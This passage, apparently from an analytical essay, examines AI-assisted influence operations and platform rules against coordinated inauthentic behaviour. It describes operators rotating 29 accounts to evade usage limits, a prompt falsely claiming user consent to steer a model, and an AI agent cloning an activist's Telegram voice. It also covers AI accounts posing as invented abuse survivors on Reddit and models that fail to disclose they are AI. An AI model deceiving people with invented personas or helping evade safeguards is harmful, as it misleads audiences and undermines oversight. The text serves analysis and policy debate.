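A rule based on behaviour applies equally to all political opinions. In 2025 OpenAI banned a network, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write comments about the closure of the US Agency for International Development. Some of the comments praised the closure and others criticised it. A company that removed either opinion would have removed sincere people's comments and missed part of the operation. Meta found a similar mixture in Poland, where a network linked to one individual used both left-wing and right-wing fake accounts while promoting criticism of the government.

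The rule also works when everything in the posts is true. Dialog, a Russian organisation with links to the state, wanted Americans to think well of Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president. According to Meta, Dialog's network placed flattering articles on websites that publish for a fee, but it also promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about him, which would have passed a fact-check. Jakub Kalenský, in *What more could we want from social media platforms*, notes that platforms can dismiss accusations of being a "Ministry of Truth" if they leave content alone. This may help explain why the rule has lasted. Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025 but kept removing CIB networks.

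Platforms also hold the relevant evidence, such as login records and account creation dates. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a research group that studies foreign interference, argued that this lets platforms act even when nobody can establish who is responsible. They don't need to prove foreign involvement either. Good Morning America reported an earlier Meta tally in which two-thirds of more than 200 removed networks had targeted people in their own country.

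A company can enforce a neutrally worded rule unevenly, because it decides which countries and parties to investigate and could search harder for one side's networks than for the other's. Meta gives approved researchers access to material from the networks it removes, so they can check whether a removal looks justified, but they cannot use this material to find networks that Meta did not remove.

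### Ordinary organising and unclear edges

Political campaigns routinely coordinate their supporters, sending them suggested posts and asking them to use the same hashtag on the same evening. Shannon McGregor, who studies political communication, objected that a rule against coordination could cover this ordinary work. Facebook replied that its definition requires fake accounts, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021). That partly answers the objection, but it means that coordination alone proves very little and that the decision depends almost entirely on what counts as inauthentic.

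Berkman Klein Center's *What Does "Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior" Actually Mean?* (2020) quotes Evelyn Douek's main objection, from an article for Slate, that coordination and authenticity are "not binary states but matters of degree". She wrote that very little online content is truly authentic and makes no attempt to game the algorithms. For example, a singer's assistant may write her posts, and a company may ask its staff to "like" an announcement. Douek also warned that people of all kinds would exploit the ambiguity. A government could, for instance, describe a protest hashtag as inauthentic because activists had planned it.

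Facebook partly conceded the point in *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (Gleicher, 2020). It acknowledged "gray areas" between acceptable and deceptive behaviour, and promised to publish examples of lesser violations so that people could understand them better. In the same month, ISD called the policy "still somewhat cloaked in mystery".

The best answer to Douek is that many useful rules involve matters of degree. Courts decide whether a driver was careless without a precise boundary between careful and careless driving. A company can act on the obvious cases, of which there are many, and publish its reasons. This answer fails if the company stretches the rule to cover the singer's assistant. An AI company has more reason for caution than a platform because it usually has only a few requests to judge from, rather than a whole network's behaviour.

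Sincere people also spread material from covert operations. *Disinformation as Collaborative Work*, a study by Kate Starbird and colleagues at the University of Washington, examined how organised operations mix with the spontaneous behaviour of online crowds. An operator may start a rumour with ten false accounts, and ten thousand real people may then repeat it because they believe it. Meta's policy allows it to remove the operators while leaving uninvolved people and communities in place. This rightly protects the ten thousand, but by then the rumour can keep spreading without the false accounts.

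Real people who post for hidden clients are the hardest to classify. In 2025 Meta removed 67 Facebook accounts and 70 Pages belonging to a network of freelance social media managers in several African countries. The Pages posed as local news outlets and attacked African partnerships with France and the United States. About 621,400 accounts followed at least one of them. Meta thinks the freelancers were probably working for people in Russia, and that most did not know it.

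The freelancers worked independently and often used their own accounts, so they did not look much like one network under shared control, though Meta believes they took instructions from a common source outside its platforms. In explaining the removals, Meta stressed that they had tried to evade its checks on political advertising and had used fake accounts to return after being removed. Those are sound reasons, but they depend on what the freelancers did to avoid getting caught. Meta would have had much weaker grounds for acting against a more careful freelancer who declared his ads, even though his readers would still have mistaken a Russian client's Page for a local newspaper.

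### Two American campaigns of 2020

In February 2020, the Wall Street Journal reported that Michael Bloomberg's campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination was hiring hundreds of people in California as "deputy digital organizers", at $2,500 a month, to promote him to their friends by text message and on social media. Some copied the campaign's suggested posts word for word. After the Los Angeles Times asked about the identical messages, Twitter suspended about 70 accounts under its rule against platform manipulation. The campaign said it asked organisers to identify themselves on their accounts as working for Bloomberg.

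The organisers were real people promoting a real candidate from their own accounts, so they did not meet Facebook's definition of CIB. Twitter could act because its rule covered paid amplification. Facebook's definition seems to give the better result for an organiser whose profile said that she worked for Bloomberg. Her friends knew who she was and why she was posting, and the only problem with her posts was that they were repetitive. An organiser who hid the job misled her friends about the payment, which is a reason to require disclosure whether she worked alone or with five hundred colleagues.

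The other campaign came to light that September, when The Washington Post reported that Turning Point Action, a conservative group, was paying teenagers in Arizona, some of them minors, to post messages from a shared script without revealing the connection. According to *What Even Is ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior’ on Platforms?* (McGregor, 2020), most of the messages were comments and replies to news posts, and they cast doubt on the electoral process or played down the threat of Covid-19. The group described the work as sincere activism by real people.

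Facebook and Twitter removed accounts. In October, Facebook also banned Rally Forge, a marketing firm that had worked for Turning Point Action, along with 200 Facebook accounts, 55 Pages and 76 Instagram accounts. It found that some of the firm's fake accounts had posed as left-wing commenters in 2018. By 2020 the operation was also using what Facebook called "thinly veiled personas", accounts that used slightly altered versions of their owners' real names.

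The altered names helped bring the case within Facebook's definition, but they were probably the least misleading thing about it. Someone reading comments under a news story doesn't know the commenters anyway and would hardly care that one had respelled his surname, but she would care that a political organisation was paying him and other teenagers to comment. The teenagers would have misled her just as much under their exact names.

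The Bloomberg posts asked people to support Bloomberg, so readers could at least see which campaign they served. The Turning Point comments made an organised effort look like the opinions of unconnected people. A rule against astroturfing would cover the Arizona teenagers, whatever names they posted under, but not the organisers who disclosed their jobs. It would be harder for a platform to enforce, because an undisclosed agreement between real people may leave none of the technical traces that a false account does.

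### Two marketing firms that used AI

In June 2025 OpenAI described an operation it called "High Five" and linked to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines. The users had ChatGPT analyse social media posts about politics, especially President Ferdinand "Bongbong" Marcos Jr, and suggest themes for replies. For each theme, they then asked for large batches of comments, typically up to ten words long, in English and Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English. Most of the comments praised Marcos or criticised Vice-President Sara Duterte.

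The operation also ran five TikTok channels, which posted the same videos with different captions. Dozens of other accounts posted the AI-written comments under the videos. Those accounts had no videos of their own, followed nobody and typically had zero to ten followers. On Facebook, accounts, most of which had no friends, commented on stories by genuine news outlets.

A marketing firm could openly make five channels for a president's supporters, and they would be advertising if it named the client. An advertisement can still persuade people who know it is an advertisement. But fake comments work only if readers think the public wrote them, so Comm&Sense would have had little reason to post its comments if each one had said that the company wrote it for a client.

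The operation seems to have achieved little. OpenAI found thousands of comments, but those it identified online had at most single-digit numbers of replies, likes or shares. The users wanted to flood the comments on Facebook, but they posted only several hundred of the roughly 23,000 comments under one story by the broadcaster ABS-CBN. The TikTok channels had 6,000 to 12,000 followers each, and views ranged from under 100 to over a million, though some of those may have been fake as well. OpenAI rated the operation Two on the Breakout Scale.

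LKM Company, the French advertising agency, worked on a larger scale. Its network of about 70 fabricated news sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. According to Anthropic, the agency used Claude to write some articles from scratch and to rewrite real journalists' work with a political slant, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different audiences. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts commented on the articles. Most of those accounts were created in June and July 2025, around the time the websites appeared.

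On 11 September 2025, LKM's sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other, with the tone varied by region. The sites posed as unconnected local newsrooms with reporters who did not exist, and LKM's commenting accounts posed as their readers. Publishing one story in many places at once is not deceptive in itself. News agency stories routinely appear in many newspapers at once, but those newspapers usually credit the agency, and they have real owners and staff.

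Taking opposite sides did not make this deceptive either. An advertising agency may honestly work for rival parties, because everyone understands that it is paid to speak for its clients. Anthropic says LKM changed its politics according to who was paying, but it could not confirm who the customers were, so this seems to be an inference from the contradictory articles. The evidence that one account controlled all the sites is much firmer, because they shared hosting and a single deployment. Like High Five, the network drew little response from real people.

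Other operations have combined a few elaborate outlets with many simple accounts that promote them. Meta removed 1,044 Instagram accounts and 215 Facebook accounts run by an influence-for-hire operation in Israel, which automated its comments through an AI company's API. Its operators called the method "Mother-Child". An Iranian network that Meta removed in late 2025 had "creators" with detailed biographies and simpler "amplifiers" that commented on and shared their posts. An honest advertiser might want the outlets but not the fake audience, so a request to build the audience is much stronger evidence of deception than a request for an article.

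### Finding a network from its posts

Researchers outside the platforms can look for astroturfing in public posts. In *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (2020), Franziska Keller, David Schoch, Sebastian Stier and colleagues studied a campaign by South Korea's National Intelligence Service before the 2012 presidential election. Court proceedings had identified accounts its agents used, so the researchers could compare known astroturfers with ordinary users.

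The researchers expected the agents' working conditions to give them away. To make posts look spontaneous, staff have to write varied messages and post at natural times. Staff who are only doing a job have little reason to bother, so they copy and paste, and work office hours. The researchers therefore looked for pairs of accounts that repeatedly posted the same message, or shared the same post, at almost the same moment. Two strangers will occasionally do this by chance, but rarely again and again.

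The same researchers later applied the method to all the campaigns in Twitter's public archive of state-linked operations, in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (2022). They reported that on average 74% of the accounts in a campaign showed these patterns, which were negligible among the ordinary users the campaigns imitated. The result held across countries with very different politics, which supports the idea that the patterns come from the way people organise such work.

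The archive contains only campaigns that Twitter had already caught, perhaps partly because of these same patterns, so the 74% figure may be too high for more careful operators. It also dates from before operators could easily have a model rewrite every post. Giving each account its own wording removes the simplest clue, but timing and habits may remain. LKM varied the tone of its articles but published them within minutes of each other. Meta connected the African freelancers partly because they ran the same or slightly altered ads within two days and used the same odd spellings, such as "4ng0la", to avoid its filters.

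Meta found signs of generative AI in every network of coordinated inauthentic behaviour in its August 2026 report, and says that behavioural and technical signals still exposed them. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the report covers only the networks Meta caught and cannot show how many it missed.

Posting patterns can also produce false positives. Bloomberg's organisers copying the campaign's text on the same afternoon could look much like the South Korean agents, and so could fans promoting a new album. The pattern is a good reason to investigate, but it still has to be established whether the accounts misrepresent who runs them. OpenAI had unusually direct evidence of such misrepresentation in the High Five case, because the firm behind the operation had used ChatGPT to write a sales pitch describing it.

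## Stopping at invented people and impersonation

High Five's comments and LKM's news sites both relied on invented people. A model could refuse to help create such people without knowing who was paying for them or how many accounts the operator controlled. This rule would be narrower than one against hidden sources or inauthentic networks.

The reason for the rule is that the value of personal testimony depends on who gives it. A reader can check whether rents have doubled, whoever makes the claim, but "My landlord threw me out with a day's notice" is evidence only if the speaker exists and this happened to her. An invented tenant gives false testimony even if her opinions on housing policy are sensible. Fifty invented tenants also give a false impression of how many people share the problem. Their comments contain only one judgement if they all come from one office, whereas the "wisdom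 of crowds" depends on people judging independently, as *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) points out.

A model can apply the rule without taking any view on housing. The request also often shows that a persona is invented, because the user usually has to describe it. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025), which tested whether small models can stay in character, defined eight personas by ideology, tone and stylistic markers, then had the models answer 180 Reddit discussions as those personas. An operator might type much the same descriptions, but the researchers were generating replies to score them, so a description of a persona doesn't by itself show that anyone will be deceived.

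A campaign that defends its invented tenant as typical of thousands of real tenants should be able to find one who is willing to be quoted, or it can say that the story is a composite. It loses very little by doing either, unless tenants with that story are hard to find.

### Four kinds of persona

The word "persona" covers cases that have little in common. The central case is an invented person presented as real, such as the reporters on LKM's sites. This misleads readers but doesn't steal anyone's identity.

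Impersonation uses a real person's identity. It misleads readers just as an invented person does, and it also wrongs the person impersonated, who may have to answer for words she never wrote. Writing in someone's voice with her consent is different, and press officers routinely do it for ministers. Anthropic found that an operator working for Iran's Bina Cultural Observatory had Claude write in the official voice of a spokesperson for the Revolutionary Guards. If the Guards' own press office had asked for the same text, it could have been ordinary ghostwriting.

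An AI system can also mislead people by not saying that it is one, even if it has no invented biography. A party's chatbot might be called Sam and discuss pensions without claiming to be a pensioner. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* argues that we can ask what a human wants and decide whether to trust them, whereas we don't know why a computer is saying what it says. This worry is strongest when the sponsor is hidden too. If Sam says which party it works for, voters know roughly as much about its motives as they would about a paid canvasser's. In the labelling experiment described earlier, telling people that an AI wrote a policy argument also did little to weaken the argument's effect.

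Finally, some personas are harmless because no audience is asked to believe in them or treats what they say as evidence. They include characters in novels and satire, actors in advertisements, the hostile journalist a model plays so that a candidate can practise for an interview, and marketers' customer profiles ("Maria, 34, rents a flat, worries about bills"). The Emirati-linked operator described earlier gave Claude a persona called "Deadshot". Nobody was asked to believe in that persona, but the reports and testimony the operator had Claude write were deceptive.

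A harmless persona can become deceptive, without any change to the text, when someone presents it as a real person. For example, someone might open a social media account in an invented woman's name and post about her bills, or a campaign might publish the answers of a hundred simulated voters as a poll. Viewers expect an actor in a hospital advertisement to play a nurse, but they may feel cheated if she looks into the camera and says that the government closed her ward. In each case, a model could write the profile, simulation or script but decline to help present it as real.

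The audience's understanding can also change. *RealityTest* (2026), a study by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the term "consensual immersion" for companionship or role-play with something the user knows to be an AI, and notes that this awareness may fade. That is a good reason for a model to drop the role when the user sincerely asks what it is.

### The University of Zurich experiment

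The best-documented case of AI models posing as invented people comes from an academic study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its author a "delta".

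According to the researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the system assigned each new post at random to one of three groups. In the first, the models received only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, a model trained on comments that had previously won deltas wrote the reply. For each post, the system produced 16 candidate replies, and an AI judge chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the chosen reply, and a semi-automated account posted it, usually after about 15 minutes.

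According to the draft, the replies earned deltas 17% of the time in the first group, 18% in the second and 9% in the third, compared with about 3% for human commenters. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but discarded more than half after those posts were deleted, so these results rest on 478. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about 8%, which is lower than any of the three groups' rates. The totals may include follow-up replies and comments on deleted posts. Even so, the gap is a reason for caution about the claim that the accounts were three to six times as persuasive as people.

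Many of the accounts used invented personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that described being a male survivor of statutory rape, one that criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man" and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Another claimed to have been a surrogate mother and argued against banning paid surrogacy.

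The study's instructions apparently did not treat inventing a persona as lying. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a prompt that prohibited deception about "facts and real events" but added "you are allowed to make up a persona". On a forum where people cite their own lives as evidence, that exception undid much of the prohibition. Willison also saw that it spoiled the comparison with humans, because people who invent convenient life stories may be more persuasive than people who stick to the truth, whether or not an AI is involved.

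The comments only partly support that explanation. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of them after Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive. They found that 42.9% made a first-person claim to some identity, 64.7% appealed to personal experience, and only 3.9% mentioned formal credentials. But the accounts also cited outside sources in about three-quarters of their comments, and relied on them more heavily, relative to experience, than human commenters did. The invented lives, the citations or both may have helped. The archive can't be used to determine which, because it doesn't record which model or group produced each comment.

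A rule against invented people would have blocked roughly half of this material, including the comments in which an AI posed as an abuse survivor and a shelter worker. It would have allowed a comment defending the quality of Costco's chicken, which claimed no identity, although its readers also didn't know that an AI had written it.

### Why the results were never published

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the study on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers defended the study by saying that people on the forum ask for arguments against their own views, that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had reviewed every comment for harm. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against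 AI-generated comments but thought the subject important enough to justify it.

The moderators replied that an experiment's novelty doesn't excuse running it on people without their consent. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. One moderator said the accounts had broken Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation. That uses the word loosely, since the researchers hadn't copied a specific person, but the complaint was that readers believed in a survivor who did not exist.

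The university at first said that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, though it formally warned the lead researcher. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with Reddit's rules, but the advice was not binding. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they later apologised and permanently stopped using the data.

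The prompt for guessing users' characteristics also misled the model. It falsely claimed that those users had given informed consent and told the model not to worry about ethics. A model that relies on its user's claims about consent can therefore end up helping with deception it is supposed to refuse.

The researchers didn't need to invent a rape survivor to study how persuasion works among people who don't know they are being watched. The question is serious, and their strongest argument is that laboratory studies can't answer it. Leaving out the invented personal histories would have given them a cleaner comparison between AI and human arguments.

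### A copied activist and invented Iranians

The Zurich accounts posed as invented people. Another operation impersonated someone its targets already knew. Anthropic linked that operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI).

The operators used an AI agent built on Claude to clone a real activist's personal Telegram account. They had Claude read roughly 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, told it in Persian that it was now that person, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that an AI was helping to write the messages. The impersonation accounts also sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

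Impersonation can do more damage in a private chat than in a public comment because people confide in friends. The operators analysed about 51,944 archived messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Separately, they collected information from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside the country by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. Someone who criticised the government to a man he trusted was adding to a file that could endanger him if it leaked. Even if the activist had agreed to lend his name, his contacts would still not have consented to being profiled.

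The same operation used invented people. To promote a ten-point plan by the NCRI's president, Maryam Rajavi, the operators generated an avatar for each article, animated it and gave it a Persian voice. They styled the avatars as average Iranians and hid that AI had made them. A party can put an animated figure in an advertisement without fooling anyone, but these avatars would have looked like evidence that ordinary people in Iran supported an exiled movement, which is disputed and hard for outsiders to check.

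At least four of the people involved worked for official NCRI media outlets. Anthropic suspects the operation was centrally directed but could not verify to what extent. It also could not confirm how much genuine engagement the accounts attracted. It rated the operation Two on the Breakout Scale.

### Laws on undisclosed bots

Legislators have mostly dealt with AI systems that don't identify themselves, and less with invented people. California's BOT Act, in effect since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The prohibition applies only if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A bot complies if it clearly discloses that it is a bot. The act defines a bot as an automated account where substantially all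 of the actions or posts are not the result of a person.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is broader and newer. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people have had to design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI produced it, unless a human has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it.

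*RealityTest* describes both laws as requiring AI systems to disclose their artificial nature, but the California act requires much less. It would probably not have covered the Zurich accounts, which were not selling anything or trying to influence an election. The researchers could also have argued that the accounts were not bots because a person approved every comment. Article 50 did not yet apply. Researchers running a similar project today might claim its exception for human review, though someone would have to accept editorial responsibility for the invented survivor. The same difficulty arises when a campaign worker pastes AI-written comments into accounts with made-up names. The accounts aren't bots under the California act because a person operates them, and the worker can say that he reviewed the text.

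Disclosure on request is also unreliable in practice. RealityTest gave 17 text models roles such as bank agent or AI companion, with no instruction about disclosure, and had them answer questions written by real people. When asked directly, with questions like "Are you a bot?", the models said they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 13% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 86% for the later GPT-5.1. The researchers counted evasive answers as failures, so a low score doesn't mean that a model usually claimed to be human. A single instruction to suppress disclosure brought even the best models below 30%. Only 31% of the participants' responses asked the question directly.

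### People who need a pseudonym

It matters who wrote the Zurich comments even though almost everyone on Reddit uses a pseudonym, an objection that a reader raised in a comment on Retraction Watch's article. A pseudonym only withholds who the writer is, whereas the writer who used the words "as a Black man" claimed an identity so that readers would give the argument more weight.

The objection is stronger when it comes from people in danger. Schroeder and colleagues warn that policies requiring real identities may deter bots but also endanger dissidents, activists and whistleblowers. They suggest verified but anonymous posting, in which a service confirms that a real person is behind an account without publishing the name. They admit that this is not a complete solution, because millions of people online lack identification, biometric checks threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified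 accounts.

People have long argued anonymously, and a model can refuse to invent people without interfering with most pseudonymous users, because it doesn't need their real names. A harder case is a user who needs false details as well as a false name. Suppose an Iranian nurse wants to describe the injuries she treated after a protest. To avoid arrest, she asks the model to change her city and add ten years to her age, which, strictly speaking, means describing a person who does not exist.

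The model should still help her, because the experience is real and the changes only hide whose it was. Invented details are a problem when they are the reason readers believe the claim. Readers believe her because she treated the injured, whatever her age. If she were accusing a particular hospital, however, changing the city could put the blame on the wrong people.

A model can't confirm that a user is really a nurse, so the rule against invented people will let some liars through. The rule works better when a user asks for twenty nurses of different ages from different towns, each with her own account of the same protest, because protecting one real witness doesn't require inventing twenty. The user may be writing a play, and the model can ask.

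### AI swarms

Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* in 2026 that operators could soon run thousands of personas with little human help. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they say, adapt to responses in real time, need minimal supervision and can work across platforms. Unlike the copy-and-paste accounts described earlier, these agents could each develop a different voice, spend months in a community and test which arguments its members respond to.

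Schroeder and colleagues most fear "synthetic consensus", where people change their opinions because many apparently independent neighbours seem to agree. They also describe swarms harassing a journalist or politician with abuse that looks spontaneous. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) applies the warning to Africa and suggests that operators could combine language with other identity cues to make a persona pass as a member of a particular group. It presents this as a plausible scenario and draws heavily on Schroeder and colleagues, so it adds little independent evidence.

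Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is projection. They call the routes to harm "conditional claims" and say the outcome depends partly on how platforms rank posts and what they reward. The historical evidence they cite is also mixed. In the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could remove the limits of cost and speed that held back such human-run operations. It is less clear that AI would solve the problem of reaching people outside that 1%.

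The Zurich experiment supports one part of the warning. According to *Can AI Change Your View?*, in four months of posting, no user raised the concern that AI had written the comments. But the archive's 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so the accounts hardly ever appeared together. They posted false testimony individually and did not try to fake a consensus.

The MEK-aligned operation came closer to a swarm. Its agents had long-term memory files and could keep producing content without a person directing each session, and one held live conversations. People were still heavily involved, and a committee approved content. The Malaysian platform described earlier was less sophisticated but managed about a thousand fake accounts, with a routine to make each look established before use. Anthropic found no sign that its material spread into real communities.

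If swarms do arrive, a model that refuses to invent people could deny operators some of the personas they need, but not all, because operators can run openly released models on their own computers, where no AI company sees the request.

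## Stopping at false content

An invented witness is one kind of falsehood. Under a broader rule, a model would refuse to write false claims or fabricate evidence, no matter who asks or how many accounts will post the result.

The first argument for this rule is that false content causes harm that is easy to identify. A voter who reads that polling day is Wednesday, when it is Tuesday, may lose her vote, whether a foreign government, a rival party or a careless neighbour misled her. False claims also hurt the people they describe, such as a doctor falsely accused of selling vaccines on the black market. Rules about hidden sources and fake accounts prevent these harms only when the speaker is hiding their identity.

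The rule also puts very little burden on honest users. A campaigner wouldn't have to tell the model who she is, who is paying her or where she will publish. The rule would not have stopped McIntyre from getting help with her unsigned leaflet.

### Invented news in Bangladesh

In the fullest example, reported by Anthropic, one person in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh, used 29 Claude accounts to produce invented news, rotating through them to get around usage limits and avoid detection. A program called "fake_news_3.py" asked Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions, or about 100 batches. Claude could not generate images, so the operator probably took the descriptions to another company's model.

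The stories, in Bengali, supported the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising. They accused its opponents, including student protest leaders, of being foreign agents or wanting Taliban-style government. The operator turned them into audio and video for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, aimed at rural party supporters with limited literacy. The operator wanted the material "hot and aggressive" and simple, "so even village people understand", and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

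A rule against false content applies directly to this case. If the program supplied only topics, as Anthropic's description suggests, Claude could see the problem without knowing anything about Bangladesh, because a news story written without any reporting is fiction. A novelist or a journalism teacher might also ask for fictional headlines, so Claude would also need some sign that the user meant to publish them as news, which the operator's own words provided here.

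### Four ways to mislead

Most misleading political content is less obvious than this, and a model needs different information to detect each kind. Suppose a council candidate is campaigning about her local hospital.

| Kind of deception | What the candidate publishes | What a model would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | "The mayor has closed the emergency ward", although it is open | Whether the ward is open |
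| Misleading selection | "Waiting times have risen by a fifth under this mayor", without adding that they rose by more in every other town | The figures she left out |
| Fabricated evidence | A forged memo in which the mayor orders the closure | Whether the memo is genuine, which is obvious if she asks the model to write it |
| Removed uncertainty | "The ward will close in May", based on a rumour from one nurse | How good her evidence is, which is clearer if she asks the model to delete "according to one nurse" |

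Fabricated evidence is the easiest of these to refuse. A forged memo misleads readers even if the mayor does plan to close the ward, because they will treat it as proof. The Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic forged documents from the country's gendarmerie and defence ministry, working from original design files. The platform aimed at Malaysia produced fabricated dossiers. Honest users rarely need forgeries, apart from film-makers and people running training exercises, who can label them.

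Misleading selection is the hardest to refuse because every sentence may be true. LKM, the French agency, had Claude add political angles to stories that had none and move stories to unrelated regions without their original context. But every writer leaves things out, and a candidate has no duty to include her opponent's best figures. A model could offer her the comparison with other towns, but very few campaigns could use a model that refused to write the leaflet without it.

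### How Russian state media made claims look confirmed

Anthropic also removed four accounts that used Claude to do editorial work for Russian state media. One user was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of a Russian state-owned news network. This user gave Claude Romanian and Moldovan news, polling data and opposition social media posts, and had it write articles in Russian. The articles appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency. A network of Russian and Moldovan outlets then repeated them.

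Anthropic calls the result "false verification loops". Someone who saw a story on Telegram and then on three websites might think four newsrooms had checked it, when all four relied on the same article. The user behind these loops also spread fabricated, defamatory claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. Another user, a contractor, wrote articles for Sputnik's Spanish-language service and fed the same output to a supposedly independent Telegram channel, which made pro-Kremlin narratives look like local commentary.

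Repetition makes a claim look better supported without changing the claim itself, and editing can do the same. In one case tied to a Russian state media operation, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. Anthropic does not say what the claims were or whether Claude complied. Even if the claims later proved true, calling them confirmed would have misled readers about the evidence available at the time.

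Editors remove caveats for good reasons too. Headlines have little room, and many drafts use "possibly" and "reportedly" more than they need to. An AI assistant can shorten "officials have not yet been able to confirm" to "unconfirmed" without misleading anyone. If the user asks for "confirmed", the assistant can ask what new evidence there is.

Vague attribution can also hide missing evidence. The operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to citing anonymous sources. Reporters sometimes have to keep a source anonymous, but a propagandist can also cite an anonymous source that doesn't exist.

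These requests matter partly because state media already have audiences. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where radio, satellite and television stations carried the material, although it could not tell how much of the Russian outlets' total output involved Claude. One post it matched to Claude's text had about 2,000 views.

### Covert campaigns that need no lies

A covert campaign may not need false claims. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, both probably from China. Users in the first group, which OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", posed as Americans and posted that AI data centres were raising ordinary families' electricity bills. They were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments.

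The operators asked ChatGPT for comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auctions, which pay power suppliers to be available when demand is high. They based the strips on a real regional newspaper's reporting and posted their comments and images on X alongside links to genuine news stories. OpenAI objected that foreign operators were covertly joining a "legitimate debate", and did not claim that the argument about prices was false.

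The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", asked for short comments and cartoons criticising American tariffs and accusing the United States of seeking technological dominance. That accusation is mostly opinion, so a fact-checker could do little with it. The users also specified that cartoons should show President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user called their own accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. Some of the group's other material was objectionable for different reasons, including comments that used anti-Jewish tropes.

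Accounts on X that seemed to belong to the same network made the plainly false claim that their ChatGPT data had been compromised, but none appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. A rule against false content would therefore have given ChatGPT little reason to refuse the comments about electricity and tariffs, and would not have stopped the false claim. OpenAI rated the activity One on the Breakout Scale, and most posts drew little or no response.

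The data centre campaign also shows why an AI company might not want to enforce a rule against false content. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it would have been judging whether criticism of its own industry was true. It could avoid that by banning the operators for posing as Americans, which would be deceptive whatever effect data centres have on electricity bills.

### Open campaigns that exaggerate

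Candidates who sign everything they publish still exaggerate. "My opponent wants to destroy our hospitals" is almost never literally true, but most voters understand it as an attack on the opponent's budget. "My plan will create 5,000 jobs" is a prediction, which nobody can check until after the vote. A strict rule against false content would stop a model from writing many ordinary speeches and advertisements.

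Other political content is deliberately false but deceives nobody. National Law Review's *Don't California My Arizona* (2026) describes AI-generated videos that supporters made of Spencer Pratt, a candidate in the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race. The videos showed him as a Jedi and as Batman confronting Mayor Karen Bass, who appeared as the Joker.

Satire is harder to judge when it is realistic. In 2024 Christopher Kohls, a conservative commentator, made a parody advertisement with an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that Harris appears to say in it that she is the Democratic candidate because Joe Biden exposed his senility in a debate. Elon Musk shared the video. Soon afterwards California passed laws against deceptive election deepfakes (realistic but fake images, audio or video), and Kohls went to court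 over them.

### Lies in politics and lies in advertising

American law gives false political speech considerable protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have received military medals. Governments can still punish some lies, including fraud and defamation, but usually only when the lie causes someone specific harm or brings the liar a material benefit.

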